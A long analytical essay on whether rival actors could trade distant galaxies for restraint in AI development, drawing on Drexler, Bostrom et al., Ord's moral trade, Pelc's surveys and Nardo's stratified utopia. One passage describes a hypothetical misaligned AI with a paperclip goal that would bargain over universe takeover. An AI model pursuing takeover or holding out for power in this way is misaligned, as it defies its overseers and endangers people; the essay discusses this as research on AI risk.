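# Trading distant cosmic resources for restraint over advanced AI: bargains between linear valuers and satiable actors

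## Why shared abundance persuades some actors and not others

Advanced artificial intelligence could multiply the resources that people control, first on Earth and later, through automated spacecraft, among other stars and galaxies. Rivals who expect this can agree in advance on who gets what and then develop the technology carefully, or they can race, and perhaps fight, for a lead large enough to let one of them take nearly everything. Which they prefer depends partly on how much more they would want once they were rich. A government that wants long, safe and comfortable lives for its citizens could provide them with a small part of one galaxy, while someone who wants the universe to hold as many happy lives as possible could use every galaxy within reach.

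*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) estimates that probes from Earth could eventually settle 10^18 to 10^20 stars, provided no other civilisation is already there.

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that expansion on anything like this scale should make sharing attractive to almost everyone. He made the case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), a talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global, and returned to it in an essay with the same title (Drexler, 2024). "Paretotopian" plays on "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

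Drexler's argument, which he summarized in his talk as "greed brings risk", starts with two actors dividing a fixed stock of one unit. Whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but if one takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with 0.15 units, well below the half unit it started with (assuming an equal split at the outset). Each therefore has reason to attempt the grab and to fear it. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, even the loser of a 90–10 split holds 100 units, 200 times what it had. For the winner, going from half of the total to 90% seems small compared with going from half a unit to 500. A grab still invites resistance and possibly war, so the sensible course is to aim for a division that the others will accept as reasonably fair.

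Rivals have not had to reason this way before. Drexler puts the usual rate of world growth at 3.5% a year, at which a thousandfold expansion takes about two centuries. He expects AI to bring growth on that scale within the period a single decision covers.

### Three ways to value resources

Drexler's argument needs actors whose appetite weakens as they grow richer. He uses logarithmic utility for illustration, which is a common assumption about people and money, but it is only one of the possibilities. If Q is the quantity of resources that an actor ends up with, three kinds of valuation matter here:

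- **Linear.** Value is proportional to Q. The thousandth galaxy is worth as much as the first.
- **Logarithmic.** Value is ln Q, so each doubling adds the same amount (about 0.69). Going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Value never stops rising, but it rises very slowly.
- **Satiable.** Value approaches a ceiling. One convenient formula is Q/(Q+1), which gives an actor half of everything it could ever want from 1 unit, 90% from 9 units and 99% from 99.

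These curves also determine how an actor treats gambles. On the standard theory of rational choice, an actor rates a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For a linear valuer, that sum depends only on the average quantity of resources, so a coin flip between 0 and 1,000 units is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed 500. Such an actor is risk-neutral. An actor whose curve flattens prefers the guaranteed 500, because gaining another 500 units would add less value than losing the 500 would remove.

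Economists call the second actor risk-averse. Here the term means only that extra resources are worth less to an actor that already has plenty, not that the actor is anxious. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example. A risk-averse agent of the kind the paper recommends takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, while a risk-neutral agent takes the gamble because it pays $50 on average.

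### A thousandfold expansion in numbers

These three actors can be placed in Drexler's example, where two rivals each start with 0.5 units, the total grows to 1,000, and an agreed split would give each 500. One rival considers grabbing 900 and leaving 100 for the other. If the grab fails, the grabber is assumed to end up with its original 0.5. The calculations below find how likely success must be before each actor would prefer the grab to a certain 500. These and the other calculations on this example are this report's, not Drexler's.

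| Valuation | Chance of success needed after growth of 50% | Chance of success needed after thousandfold growth | Sure amount worth as much as an even chance of 900 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% | 450 units |
| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% | 21 units |
| Satiable, Q/(Q+1) | 39% | 99.9% | 2 units |

For the logarithmic actor, the sure split is worth ln(500/0.5), or 6.91, more than the starting position, and a successful grab is worth ln(900/0.5), or 7.50, more. The gain from the split is therefore 92% of the gain from a successful grab. For the linear actor, the gains are 499.5 and 899.5, so the split provides 56% of the gain from a successful grab.

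More growth widens the gap. After a millionfold expansion, the logarithmic actor would need a 96% chance, and the figure keeps rising towards 100% with further growth. Abundance does little to persuade the linear actor. Its figure stays at 56% however large the expansion, because once the starting stock is negligible, only the ratio of the two shares, 50 to 90, matters to it.

The last column of the table gives each actor's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as the gamble. A linear valuer with an even chance of winning wants about 450 units to stand down, which an equal split covers. With an 80% chance of taking 900 units, it wants 720, so an equal split is no longer enough. A logarithmic actor with the same 80% chance would settle for about 201. An equal split of a vast boom could therefore hold back a front-runner in an AI race who values resources logarithmically,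 but not an equally well-placed one who values them linearly.

### Drexler's caveats

Logarithmic utility alone does not establish Drexler's conclusion. On a logarithmic scale, 90% of a total is worth 0.59 more than 50% of it, whether the total is 1.5 units or 1,000. Growth therefore doesn't change the reward for a successful grab, but it increases the gain from fair sharing that an actor forfeits if its grab fails, from 0.41 after 50% growth to 6.91 after thousandfold growth.

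In a note on perspective, Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. A logarithmic formula gives equal value to a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 and a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would want the first far more. Drexler infers that people judge value from their position when they choose, and that the larger rise looks very small from a modest starting point. This makes real people more satiable than a logarithmic formula implies.

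He says explicitly that the argument also depends on the actors facing what is in effect one decision that spans the whole expansion. I think this condition is easy to underrate. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If a logarithmic actor looks only one doubling ahead, an agreed split takes it from 0.5 units to 1, a successful grab takes it to 1.8, and it needs only a 54% chance of success to prefer the grab. Governments and firms that look no further than the next budget or the next model would face the boom as a series of such contests.

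The results also depend on what the loser receives. If the loser still received 100 units, a logarithmic actor would grab at any chance of winning above 73%, again regardless of the size of the boom, and a linear one at any chance above 50%. Nobody knows whether the runner-up in a race for advanced AI would get a tenth of the gains or nothing, and the logarithmic actor's caution depends heavily on the answer. The answer matters little to the satiable actor because, on the formula above, the difference between 100 and 900 units is less than 1% of everything it could want.

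Drexler's other caveats concern things that resource totals don't capture. People compete for rank, and abundance cannot give everyone the top place. He thinks abundance can make this competition less intense, because everyone can have a high standard of living despite large gaps in wealth. In the talk's example, billionaires build starships while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. He simply calls the desire for power over other people problematic.

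Security is the more serious gap. Drexler holds that defence can be made stable even between very unequal parties, so that one actor's wealth need not threaten another's safety. He does not argue for this in the essay, though he grants that it is central to whether his outcomes are possible. If he is wrong, a satiable state would still have to keep pace with its rival to protect what it has, and so would compete for resources like a linear actor.

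### Who values resources linearly

Total utilitarians are the clearest case of linear valuers. They hold that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, and another planet of happy people adds as much to that total as the planet before it. Forethought's *Is Eutopia the Default Outcome* gives risk-neutral total utilitarianism as its example of an unbounded view, on which any quantity of value is attainable with enough happy people. A total utilitarian who dislikes gambling with that total would not be a linear valuer in the sense used here.

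A view is linear if it treats each parcel of resources as adding to the value of the world independently of the others. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025) estimates that our civilisation could affect some 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The essay then compares a guaranteed utopia of the familiar kind, confined to the solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. A linear valuer prefers the gamble by an enormous margin. The essay defines a near-best future as one that achieves more than 90% of the best feasible value, so the gamble's expected value is at least that of 180,000 ideal galaxies.

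Most people find this preference alarming, and Forethought grants that it can look fanatical. The essay argues that putting an upper limit on value often doesn't avoid it. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, then anything humanity does changes the total only slightly. Within that small range, value still rises almost linearly with the resources humanity uses well. Someone with a bounded theory of this kind would therefore bargain over galaxies much as a linear valuer does.

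For a moral view to be satiable in practice, it has to place a fairly low ceiling on the difference that humanity itself makes. But some such views score good and bad things separately and then add the two scores. Suppose one solar system's worth of flourishing provides more than half of the maximum good score, and bad things are scored symmetrically. One solar system's worth of misery, anywhere in a settled universe, then cancels more than half of the maximum good score. People with these values need few resources for themselves, but they would care very much about what others did with the rest.

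Probably few actors are linear valuers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes values on a cosmic scale as very unusual today and more likely among altruistically minded people. Bostrom and colleagues likewise assume that the value of extra wealth falls fairly fast for most actors. But these judgements are about humans, and AI systems could be different.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* imagines an AI system that has ended up with the goal of making paperclips, contrary to its developers' intentions. If every unit of resources yields the same number of paperclips, the system values resources linearly and is therefore risk-neutral. If it thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would refuse any offer of less than half the universe for its cooperation. The same reasoning applies to any goal that more resources always advance at the same rate, even if the system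 does not value resources for their own sake. The paper does not claim that present systems have such goals. It recommends that companies measure how risk-averse their systems are and try to train them to be more so. It also suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why people so rarely try to take over the world. I find that plausible, but the effect of risk aversion is hard to isolate because almost nobody has had a realistic chance of succeeding.

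### What a small share can buy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn treat the division of gains as a policy question. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should change the weight that people with many different values give to particular aims. Several of their conclusions favour sharing, but some give a linear valuer much stronger reasons to share than others.

One argument for sharing the benefits of superintelligence is based on fairness. Developing superintelligence may carry some risk of human extinction, and that risk falls on everyone. For example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still bears her share of the risk. If things go well, fairness requires that she also receive a share of the benefit. This argument doesn't depend on how quickly anyone's wants are satisfied, so it applies to linear valuers as much as to others, but only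 to those who care about fairness.

Their next argument is about insurance. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or where. Since most actors would lose more from missing out than they would gain from a double share, most would do well to agree now on a scheme that redistributes some of the winnings. Bostrom and colleagues extend the point from wealth to power. They write that most people would much rather have guaranteed power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so someone who valued power linearly would be indifferent between them. Such a person would also be indifferent to a fair insurance scheme and would need some extra payment to join, just as an ordinary insurer charges a premium to take on other people's risks.

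The paper's argument from abundance, called "cornucopia", is the closest to Drexler's. Growth could become so large that a small fraction of output would almost fully satisfy many of people's wants. In the paper's example, 5% of GDP pays for a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. With the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, that requires a world economy of about $6 quadrillion, some 50 to 75 times its size then, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person took roughly 35 years to double. The paper predicts that advanced AI will shorten that interval a great deal, and cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson of a doubling every year or even every month once machines can emulate human brains.

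At that level of wealth, how generous the powerful are matters less than whether they are generous at all. If a very rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its GDP, it is important that it gives something, but whether it gives 0.1%, 1% or 10% may matter comparatively little. The paper calls this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, and applies it to resource-satiable values in general, such as basic welfare for all, the relief of animal suffering, and community and aesthetic projects. It recommends minimising the chance that the powerful turn out to have no altruism at all, even if doing so somewhat lowers the average amount.

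Shared abundance is a good argument for a guaranteed minimum share, but it does little to persuade a total utilitarian. A guaranteed 0.1% of all resources gives supporters of a basic income nearly everything they want, but gives a total utilitarian only 0.1% of the achievable value. The principle also covers only values that nobody directly opposes and that lose out only because resources are scarce. A demand that nobody anywhere create some kind of misery may not qualify, since it may require a veto over what others do with their share.

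But a linear valuer who gives up 0.1% of the cosmos loses only 0.1% of what it wants, and that share may satisfy everybody whose wants are limited. Satiable actors, in turn, lose almost nothing by giving up nearly everything beyond that share. The earlier front-runner with an 80% chance of success needed 720 of the 1,000 units to accept a deal. A logarithmic rival might resent being left with 280, but on the formula used earlier, 280 units would give a satiable rival 99.6% of everything it could ever want.

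Agreement is easier when actors differ in how much they care about where and when resources are used. Bostrom and colleagues note that most reachable stars could yield their value only over very long periods, and that patient actors may not mind the delay. A total utilitarian values a happy life equally wherever and whenever it is lived, whereas someone who wants comfort and safety for people alive today cares mostly about nearby resources that will be available soon.

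Under the proposed remedy, satiable actors would give up claims to distant resources, such as the galaxies beyond the Milky Way. In return, linear valuers would show restraint now by slowing AI development, sharing control or not trying to seize power. If each side thinks the exchange makes the world better by its own moral standards, it is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade.

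## Moral trade between people who disagree about what is good

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. Paul enjoys many vegetarian dishes but usually eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he does not think that animals matter morally. Each is frustrated that the other does so little for the cause they care about, so they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how they are keeping up.

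Paul thinks his vegetarian diet achieves nothing in itself, but it leads Victoria to send several hundred dollars a year to poor people, which he thinks is well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria cares about poverty too, and used to give about $100 a year, but she would not give 1% of her income for that alone. She gives it because a second vegetarian roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering. Both think the trade has improved the world, though neither has changed the other's mind about animals or poverty.

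### Where the gains come from

Each friend gives up something that matters little in their own view and receives something that matters more. If Paul cared about animals as much as Victoria does, he would already be a vegetarian and she would gain nothing by trading with him.

People directly opposed on one issue can also trade if they agree about something else. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two gifts would cancel out, and both like Oxfam, so they send it the whole $2,000 instead. The trade can still be worthwhile if they disagree about some of the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then see the two political gifts together as equivalent to a $500 gift to their own campaign, and should still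 trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that campaign.

Any such deal has to beat each party's fallback, which is what that party expects without an agreement. Sometimes no simple option does this for both. Ord imagines two people who spend Sunday afternoons on separate projects and would achieve more by working together, except that each would rather work alone than join the other's project. With invented numbers, suppose each values working alone at 10, joint work on their own project at 16 and joint work on the other's at 9. If the occasion recurs, they can alternate. If it doesn't, they can flip a coin, which is worth 12.5 to each. A side payment usually works better than the coin. For example, the person whose project they choose can redirect some charitable giving to a cause the other prefers.

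Ord calls a trade "pure" if both parties think the result morally better and "mixed" if only one does. For example, it would be a mixed trade if Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, because she would gain morally and the stranger would gain money. A bargain over galaxies could easily be mixed, since a total utilitarian would want the galaxies on moral grounds but a government might want slower AI development just to keep its own citizens safe. Linear valuers therefore only need partners who want something nearby more than they want distant galaxies, even if those partners' reasons aren't moral.

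### Duties, motives and promises

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can easily accept moral trade because they typically do not care who brings about a good result. Moral trade is harder to reconcile with views based on duties. Someone who believes lying is always wrong cannot offer to lie as part of a bargain, although none of Ord's examples require anyone to break such a rule. A vegetarian with a duty-based view may also think it far more important that she avoids meat herself than that other people do, and so see less point in getting Paul to avoid it. Ord doubts that she could see no point at all. If she avoids meat because it is wrong to make animals suffer, she presumably minds at least a little when others make them suffer.

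Another difficulty is that, on some duty-based views, Paul's vegetarian meals have no moral worth because he eats them to get money for the poor, not out of concern for animals. Ord replies that Victoria's act of persuading him may still have worth. He adds that societies already give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder. He answers virtue ethicists, who care about character, with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing what is just, so Paul may grow more compassionate through practice.

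A strict sense of duty can also make someone a better trading partner, because others can rely on a person who thinks it impermissible to break a promise. Ord notes in a footnote that most forms of consequentialism imply it would be wrong to go through with a deal if nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. This matters a great deal for bargains over galaxies, because the total utilitarians on the linear side are consequentialists.

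### Two kinds of trust

Ord considers insufficient trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. One is factual trust, which is confidence that a partner is doing what they promised. A customer sees the greengrocer hand over the apples, but Victoria doesn't see most of Paul's meals, and their deal has no end date.

His remedies come from ordinary commerce. Friends can take each other's word, while other people can ask to see donation receipts at the end of the tax year and call off the deal if the receipts are missing. In a single exchange, each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. With regular checks and many rounds ahead, a party caught cheating also loses the gains from later rounds. The parties can also put money into escrow and forfeit it if they break the agreement. A large enough deposit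 gives them reason to comply even when they are unlikely to be caught.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the partner would not have done the same thing without the trade. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria's 1% did not change what he eats. Ord thinks contract law cannot help here, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Long deals make the problem worse, because nobody can predict what a person would otherwise be doing many years from now. The best conditions are a short deal, such as one year, and a partner who is a friend or has a known moral character. Ord offers no institution that could replace these conditions, and this is one reason he doubts that the gains from moral trade could rival those from ordinary trade.

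Payment can also create the behaviour it is meant to stop. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start in the hope that others will pay him to give it up. Ord answers that if people strongly believed such offers made things worse overall, they would stop making them. This seems to overlook that one buyer may gain from paying one meat-eater to give up meat even if the practice as a whole encourages more people to start eating it, so buyers would have to stop making offers together.

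### How willing people are to trade with opponents

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the Oxford political scientist Pelc presented hypothetical deals like Rebecca and Christopher's to about 4,300 Americans in two survey experiments. He gave a seminar on the work in January 2025, but he marks the paper as an early draft and does not include it in his publication list.

The first study had 2,244 respondents. Each imagined planning to give $100 to a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite cause. The two could agree to send both sums to a charity that the respondent had picked from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental organisation. Pelc chose these options because American opinion on such subjects hardly follows party lines. He assigned half the respondents a deal about party donations, which 86.2% accepted, and the other half a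 deal about donations for and against abortion rights, which 73% accepted.

In the second study, Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive. He ran it from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, recruited only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 in total), and replaced the choice of charities with public park conservation. Still, 83% accepted, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones.

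Pelc's model of the choice helps explain that gap. A dollar to a donor's own party is worth γ to the donor, a dollar to the other party is worth −γ, and a dollar to the shared charity is worth α. If both donors give $100 to their parties, each scores zero. If both redirect the money to the charity, each scores 200α. If only one redirects, the cheat scores 100γ + 100α and the honest donor scores 100α − 100γ.

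On these payoffs, a completed trade is worth 200α to each donor, no matter how strong their views are. Pelc infers that stronger views make the trade less attractive, but they only increase a donor's loss if the partner breaks the deal. An honest donor should accept only if the chance that the partner keeps the deal exceeds (γ − α)/(γ + α), so donors with stronger views need more reliable partners. If α is 0.4, for example, the threshold is 43% for a donor whose γ is 1 and 67% for one whose γ is 2.

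The reasons that respondents gave in the first study fit this reading. Pelc asked everyone, including those who accepted, to pick their main reservation.

| Main reservation | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| I don't trust Taylor to keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 136 | 155 |
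| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
| None of these | 477 | 382 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,122 |

Distrust was the most common specific worry on both issues, and Pelc reports that it was especially common among people with strong views. But on abortion, more answers (329) gave one of the two objections of principle than cited distrust, and better enforcement would not satisfy those respondents.

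Before describing the deal, Pelc told some respondents about logrolling, the practice by which members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. He expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept the deal. The effect was stronger among respondents who judged actions mainly by duties, and it disappeared among those who judged mainly by consequences. Most of the sample leaned towards duties, yet large majorities accepted the deals, which supports Ord's view that such people can trade. How negotiators present a bargain may matter as much to these people as its terms. It is unclear whether consequentialists are more willing to trade in general. The first study found only weak evidence that they are, and the second found none.

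Pelc also tested whether a successful trade makes people less hostile to the other party. The draft reports a positive but statistically insignificant effect. In *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a conference abstract about the same two experiments, Pelc claims that trading may itself reduce polarization, but the draft's result is too weak to support much confidence in that.

All of these deals were imaginary, so accepting one required no real sacrifice. Attempts to set up real exchanges have had mixed results. Before the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to trade votes. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Ord reports that thousands of people posted offers and that a federal appeals court later ruled the practice lawful. Repledge, a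 2012 site for cancelling out donations to opposing parties, closed before any trades took place. Ord blames unresolved legal questions, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on a request for advice. Pelc writes that the commission eventually approved the platform and that the platform failed for lack of money. Neyman's *Getting money out of politics and into charity* proposed a similar scheme. If one campaign's donors pledged $10 million and the other's $8 million, $8 million from each side would go to charity and the first campaign would get the remaining $2 million.

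In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since then and treats them as moral trades between parties who both value the forest, but to different degrees.

### When the goods are galaxies

Conservation International paid first and then had to rely on Bolivia to protect the forest. Under the proposed cosmic bargain, the linear valuer shows restraint first and has to rely on others to pay later, when it can no longer take the restraint back. Victoria, by contrast, risks at most a year of donations, because she asks Paul about his diet at least once a year.

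Checking whether distant galaxies are used as agreed is close to impossible. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so news of who had settled it would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth. The parties would have no equivalent of yearly receipts or of the threat to end the arrangement.

Counterfactual trust looks even harder to establish. A satiable state might never have claimed distant galaxies, in which case its promise to leave them alone changes little. A total utilitarian might have developed AI slowly anyway, because human extinction would mean losing every galaxy. Each could reasonably suspect that the other would have done what it promised without a trade.

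The people who make the bargain will also be dead, or changed beyond recognition, by the time the galaxies are transferred. A total utilitarian doesn't mind if successors receive the galaxies, as long as they fill them with happy lives, but successors may want something else. Someone who wants galaxies for personal use gains nothing if the transfer happens after their death. The satiable state's successors will inherit a promise they did not make and may no longer be satiable.

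A satiable partner can compensate for some of this doubt by promising more. The front-runner considered earlier would stand down for a guaranteed 720 of the 1,000 units. If it thinks a promise has only a 75% chance of being kept, and expects nothing otherwise, it needs a promise of 960 units. The remaining 40 would still give the satiable partner almost 98% of what it could want. But if the front-runner puts that chance below 72%, even a promise of all 1,000 units is not enough.

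## Near resources for one side, distant galaxies for the other

The front-runner and its rival were dividing 1,000 identical units, so a deal could help them only because one wanted less than the other. Real resources also differ in where they are and how soon anyone can use them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group turns the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, and the second turns all the other reachable galaxies into a utopia by its own standards. Each group then has a future very close to the best it can imagine. Trade could lead to this division even if one group were much smaller than the other.

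Some reasons for trade may fade as technology advances. Investors with superintelligent advisers, for instance, would less often disagree about what an asset will be worth. But Forethought expects four differences between groups to remain:

- Location. Some people care specially about our own solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are.
- Time. Some want resources soon, perhaps to benefit people who are alive now, while others are happy to wait.
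- Risk. Even a very advanced society may be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, and some groups will mind that uncertainty more than others.
- Type of resource. Some may want rocky planets to live on, and others may want to preserve beautiful regions of space.

The first three differences favour the same division, because distant resources also arrive late and may turn out to be taken. The fourth may not depend on distance, since other galaxies also have rocky planets and beautiful regions.

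### Nardo's stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay by Cleo Nardo, works out the division in more detail. Nardo starts with a person whose values conflict, who wants to go to parties and raise children but also wants the universe to hold as much wellbeing as possible. The first sort of values, which Nardo calls "mundane", need only human-scale quantities, favour the near future and often concern particular physical things. "Exotic" values rise linearly with resources, count all times equally and treat a simulated mind as no worse than a physical one. Nardo thinks both sorts could be 99% satisfied if the near resources went to mundane values and the distant ones to exotic values.

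In Nardo's sketch, the cosmos consists of shells around the Earth. The innermost is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or inhabit simulations, and the outermost shells hold matter arranged for pure wellbeing or for ideals that nobody today could understand. The shells are ordered by strangeness, but trade is possible because the parties have different preferences about place and time. Someone might want a mechanical body and also want to live on Earth. When a reader asked whether such a person would have to leave, Nardo replied that a bargain might require it, unless the neighbours didn't object to immortal robots.

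Nardo gives this outcome a probability of about 5%, based on four premises.

| Premise | Probability | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | 75% | Resources go to the values that care about them most |
| Value composition | 50% | Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens |
| Resource compatibility | 45% | The two still want different resources at that time |
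| Persistence | 30% | The division lasts once it is in place |

The product is 5.06%. Nardo calls this a naive multiplication and says that more thought could easily change it. Multiplying is correct only if each probability is conditional on the premises above it. The result also covers every route to such an outcome, including those without negotiation, so it doesn't measure how likely a bargain is to succeed.

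Nardo argues for the first premise by listing several processes that could each produce the division. Traders could swap what they value less for what they value more, negotiators could agree on the division, and an autocrat with both sorts of values could choose it. Even war might produce it, if each side concentrated on defending the resources it cared about most. This last route is doubtful because every probe has to set out from near Earth, so whoever won the solar system could also decide who got the galaxies. One reader likewise expected a real war to end with the winner taking everything.

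On the second premise, Nardo thinks people with exotic values have more than their share of wealth and of influence over AI, and that most people hold some exotic and some mundane values. But one set of values might dominate, or an AI system with goals unlike ours might compete for the stars. Aliens might also reach many galaxies first. Nardo cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity would meet aliens after 200 million to 2 billion years and control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Nardo worries that this might be too little to satisfy mundane values, but that seems unlikely, since even at the low end the Milky Way would be only one of 100,000 galaxies.

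Resource compatibility is harder to judge. Some attachments are to particular places, and a believer who cares about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges will not accept a copy in another galaxy. Nardo, who values weekend parties, also reports feeling no joy at the thought of a universe ten times larger. But people might tell AI systems to make them as much money as possible, and those systems would then seek galaxies on their behalf. People who compete for status might want galaxies too, although Nardo replies that something so plentiful would be an unimpressive way to show off. Forethought adds that timing matters, because people who bargain now might be content once they have the goods they want most urgently, while people who are already very rich when they bargain may value each further unit as much as the last. In that case, satiable actors should make the deal before they become that rich.

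Of the premises, Nardo is least confident that the division would last. If it were certain to last, the overall probability would rise from 5% to 17%. Nardo thinks whether it lasts depends on whether commitments can bind successors and whether galaxies are easier to defend than to capture.

### The bargain in numbers

Nardo illustrates the gains with a small model. Let x be the exotic side's share of near resources and y its share of distant resources. The mundane side's utility is 100(1 − x) + (1 − y), and the exotic side's is x + 100y. The mundane side therefore cares 100 times as much about near resources as about distant ones, and the exotic side has the opposite preference.

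| Division | Mundane side | Exotic side |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both regions | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane side gets near, exotic side gets distant | 100 | 100 |
| Mundane side gets distant, exotic side gets near | 1 | 1 |
| Exotic side gets everything | 0 | 101 |

Giving one side the near resources and the other the distant galaxies is worth almost twice as much to each side as the fallback, an equal split. Each side gives up something it values at half a point and receives something it values at 50.

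Nardo applies two standard rules for choosing among possible agreements. Under one of them, the Nash solution, the best agreement is the one that gives the largest product when the two sides' gains over their fallbacks are multiplied together. Here, both sides gain 49.5 points, and the product is about 2,450. If the mundane side also gave up a tenth of the near resources, it would lose 10 points and the exotic side would gain only 0.1, so the product would fall to about 1,959.

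The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each side could gain without pushing the other below its fallback. It then selects the agreement that gives both sides the largest possible equal fraction of their maximum gains. The maximum is just under 50 points for each side. Both receive 99% of it under the near-far division, so the two rules select the same division.

The two sides could still agree to the near-far division if their influence were unequal. Suppose that without a deal they would fight over everything, and that the exotic side had an 80% chance of winning. The fallbacks would be 80.8 for the exotic side and 20.2 for the mundane side. Both would still gain from the division, and the Nash solution would still select it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would also give the exotic side about 3% of the near resources. The exotic side would refuse the plain near-far division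 only if its chance of winning were above 99%. Nardo's second premise, that the two sides have comparable influence, may therefore be stronger than a bargain requires.

Neither side in the model is satiable. The mundane side's utility rises linearly with its share of each region, so all of the gain comes from the two sides caring differently about location. A satiable mundane side could be content with part of the near region. The model is unrealistic about the exotic side too. A total utilitarian who doesn't care about location would value each region by what it could support, and the distant region is far more than 100 times as large as the near one.

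### What the linear side gives up

The linear side loses both the near resources it leaves to others and the galaxies that recede out of reach while it waits. Ord (2021) estimates both losses in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Forethought counts about 20 billion galaxies as within our influence, all of them closer than that. The Milky Way is much brighter than the average galaxy in this region. Ord puts its starlight at 4×10^37 watts and that of the whole reachable region at 4×10^46, so its share is about one-billionth. If the satiable side also wanted the rest of the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around our own, it would be asking for about one galaxy in 360 million.

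Waiting also loses little of the reachable region. Light that leaves a year later reaches one light-year less far, measured on today's scale. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year. The first row below follows from that rate, and the others are Ord's estimates.

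| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002% (about 30 galaxies) |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | Everything outside the Local Group |

A linear valuer loses about as much by giving up the Milky Way as by a five-year delay if resources are measured by starlight, or a delay of a few months if every galaxy counts equally. Stars keep burning during a delay, but they release less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilisation that could extract energy more efficiently, such as by dropping matter into black holes, would lose little from this.

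Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss should decide whether the receding galaxies are a reason for haste. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, a ten-year slowdown in AI development would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.0000002 percentage points. A patient total utilitarian who thought that slower development was even slightly safer would therefore want it without a bargain. Such a person would object to restraint mainly because it could mean giving up a chance at a decisive advantage or letting a rival catch up. A satiable actor should therefore be wary of offering much for delay alone.

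This holds only for linear valuers who do not discount the future. Someone who discounts value by 1% a year loses almost a tenth of it by waiting ten years. Offering that person distant galaxies would also be useless, since Ord calculates that settlers travelling at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to reach half of them.

Slower ships would make the near share proportionally larger. At 10% of the speed of light, settlers could reach only a thousandth as much matter, and the Milky Way's share of the starlight would rise to about one-millionth. The proportion lost to each year of delay would stay roughly the same.

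Some linear valuers might prefer to use their resources late. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord estimates that in 500 billion years the same energy could support a trillion times as much computation, though he treats this as an upper limit because hardware may not work in such cold. The linear side would still need to set out before the galaxies receded out of reach, but it could then wait to use their resources.

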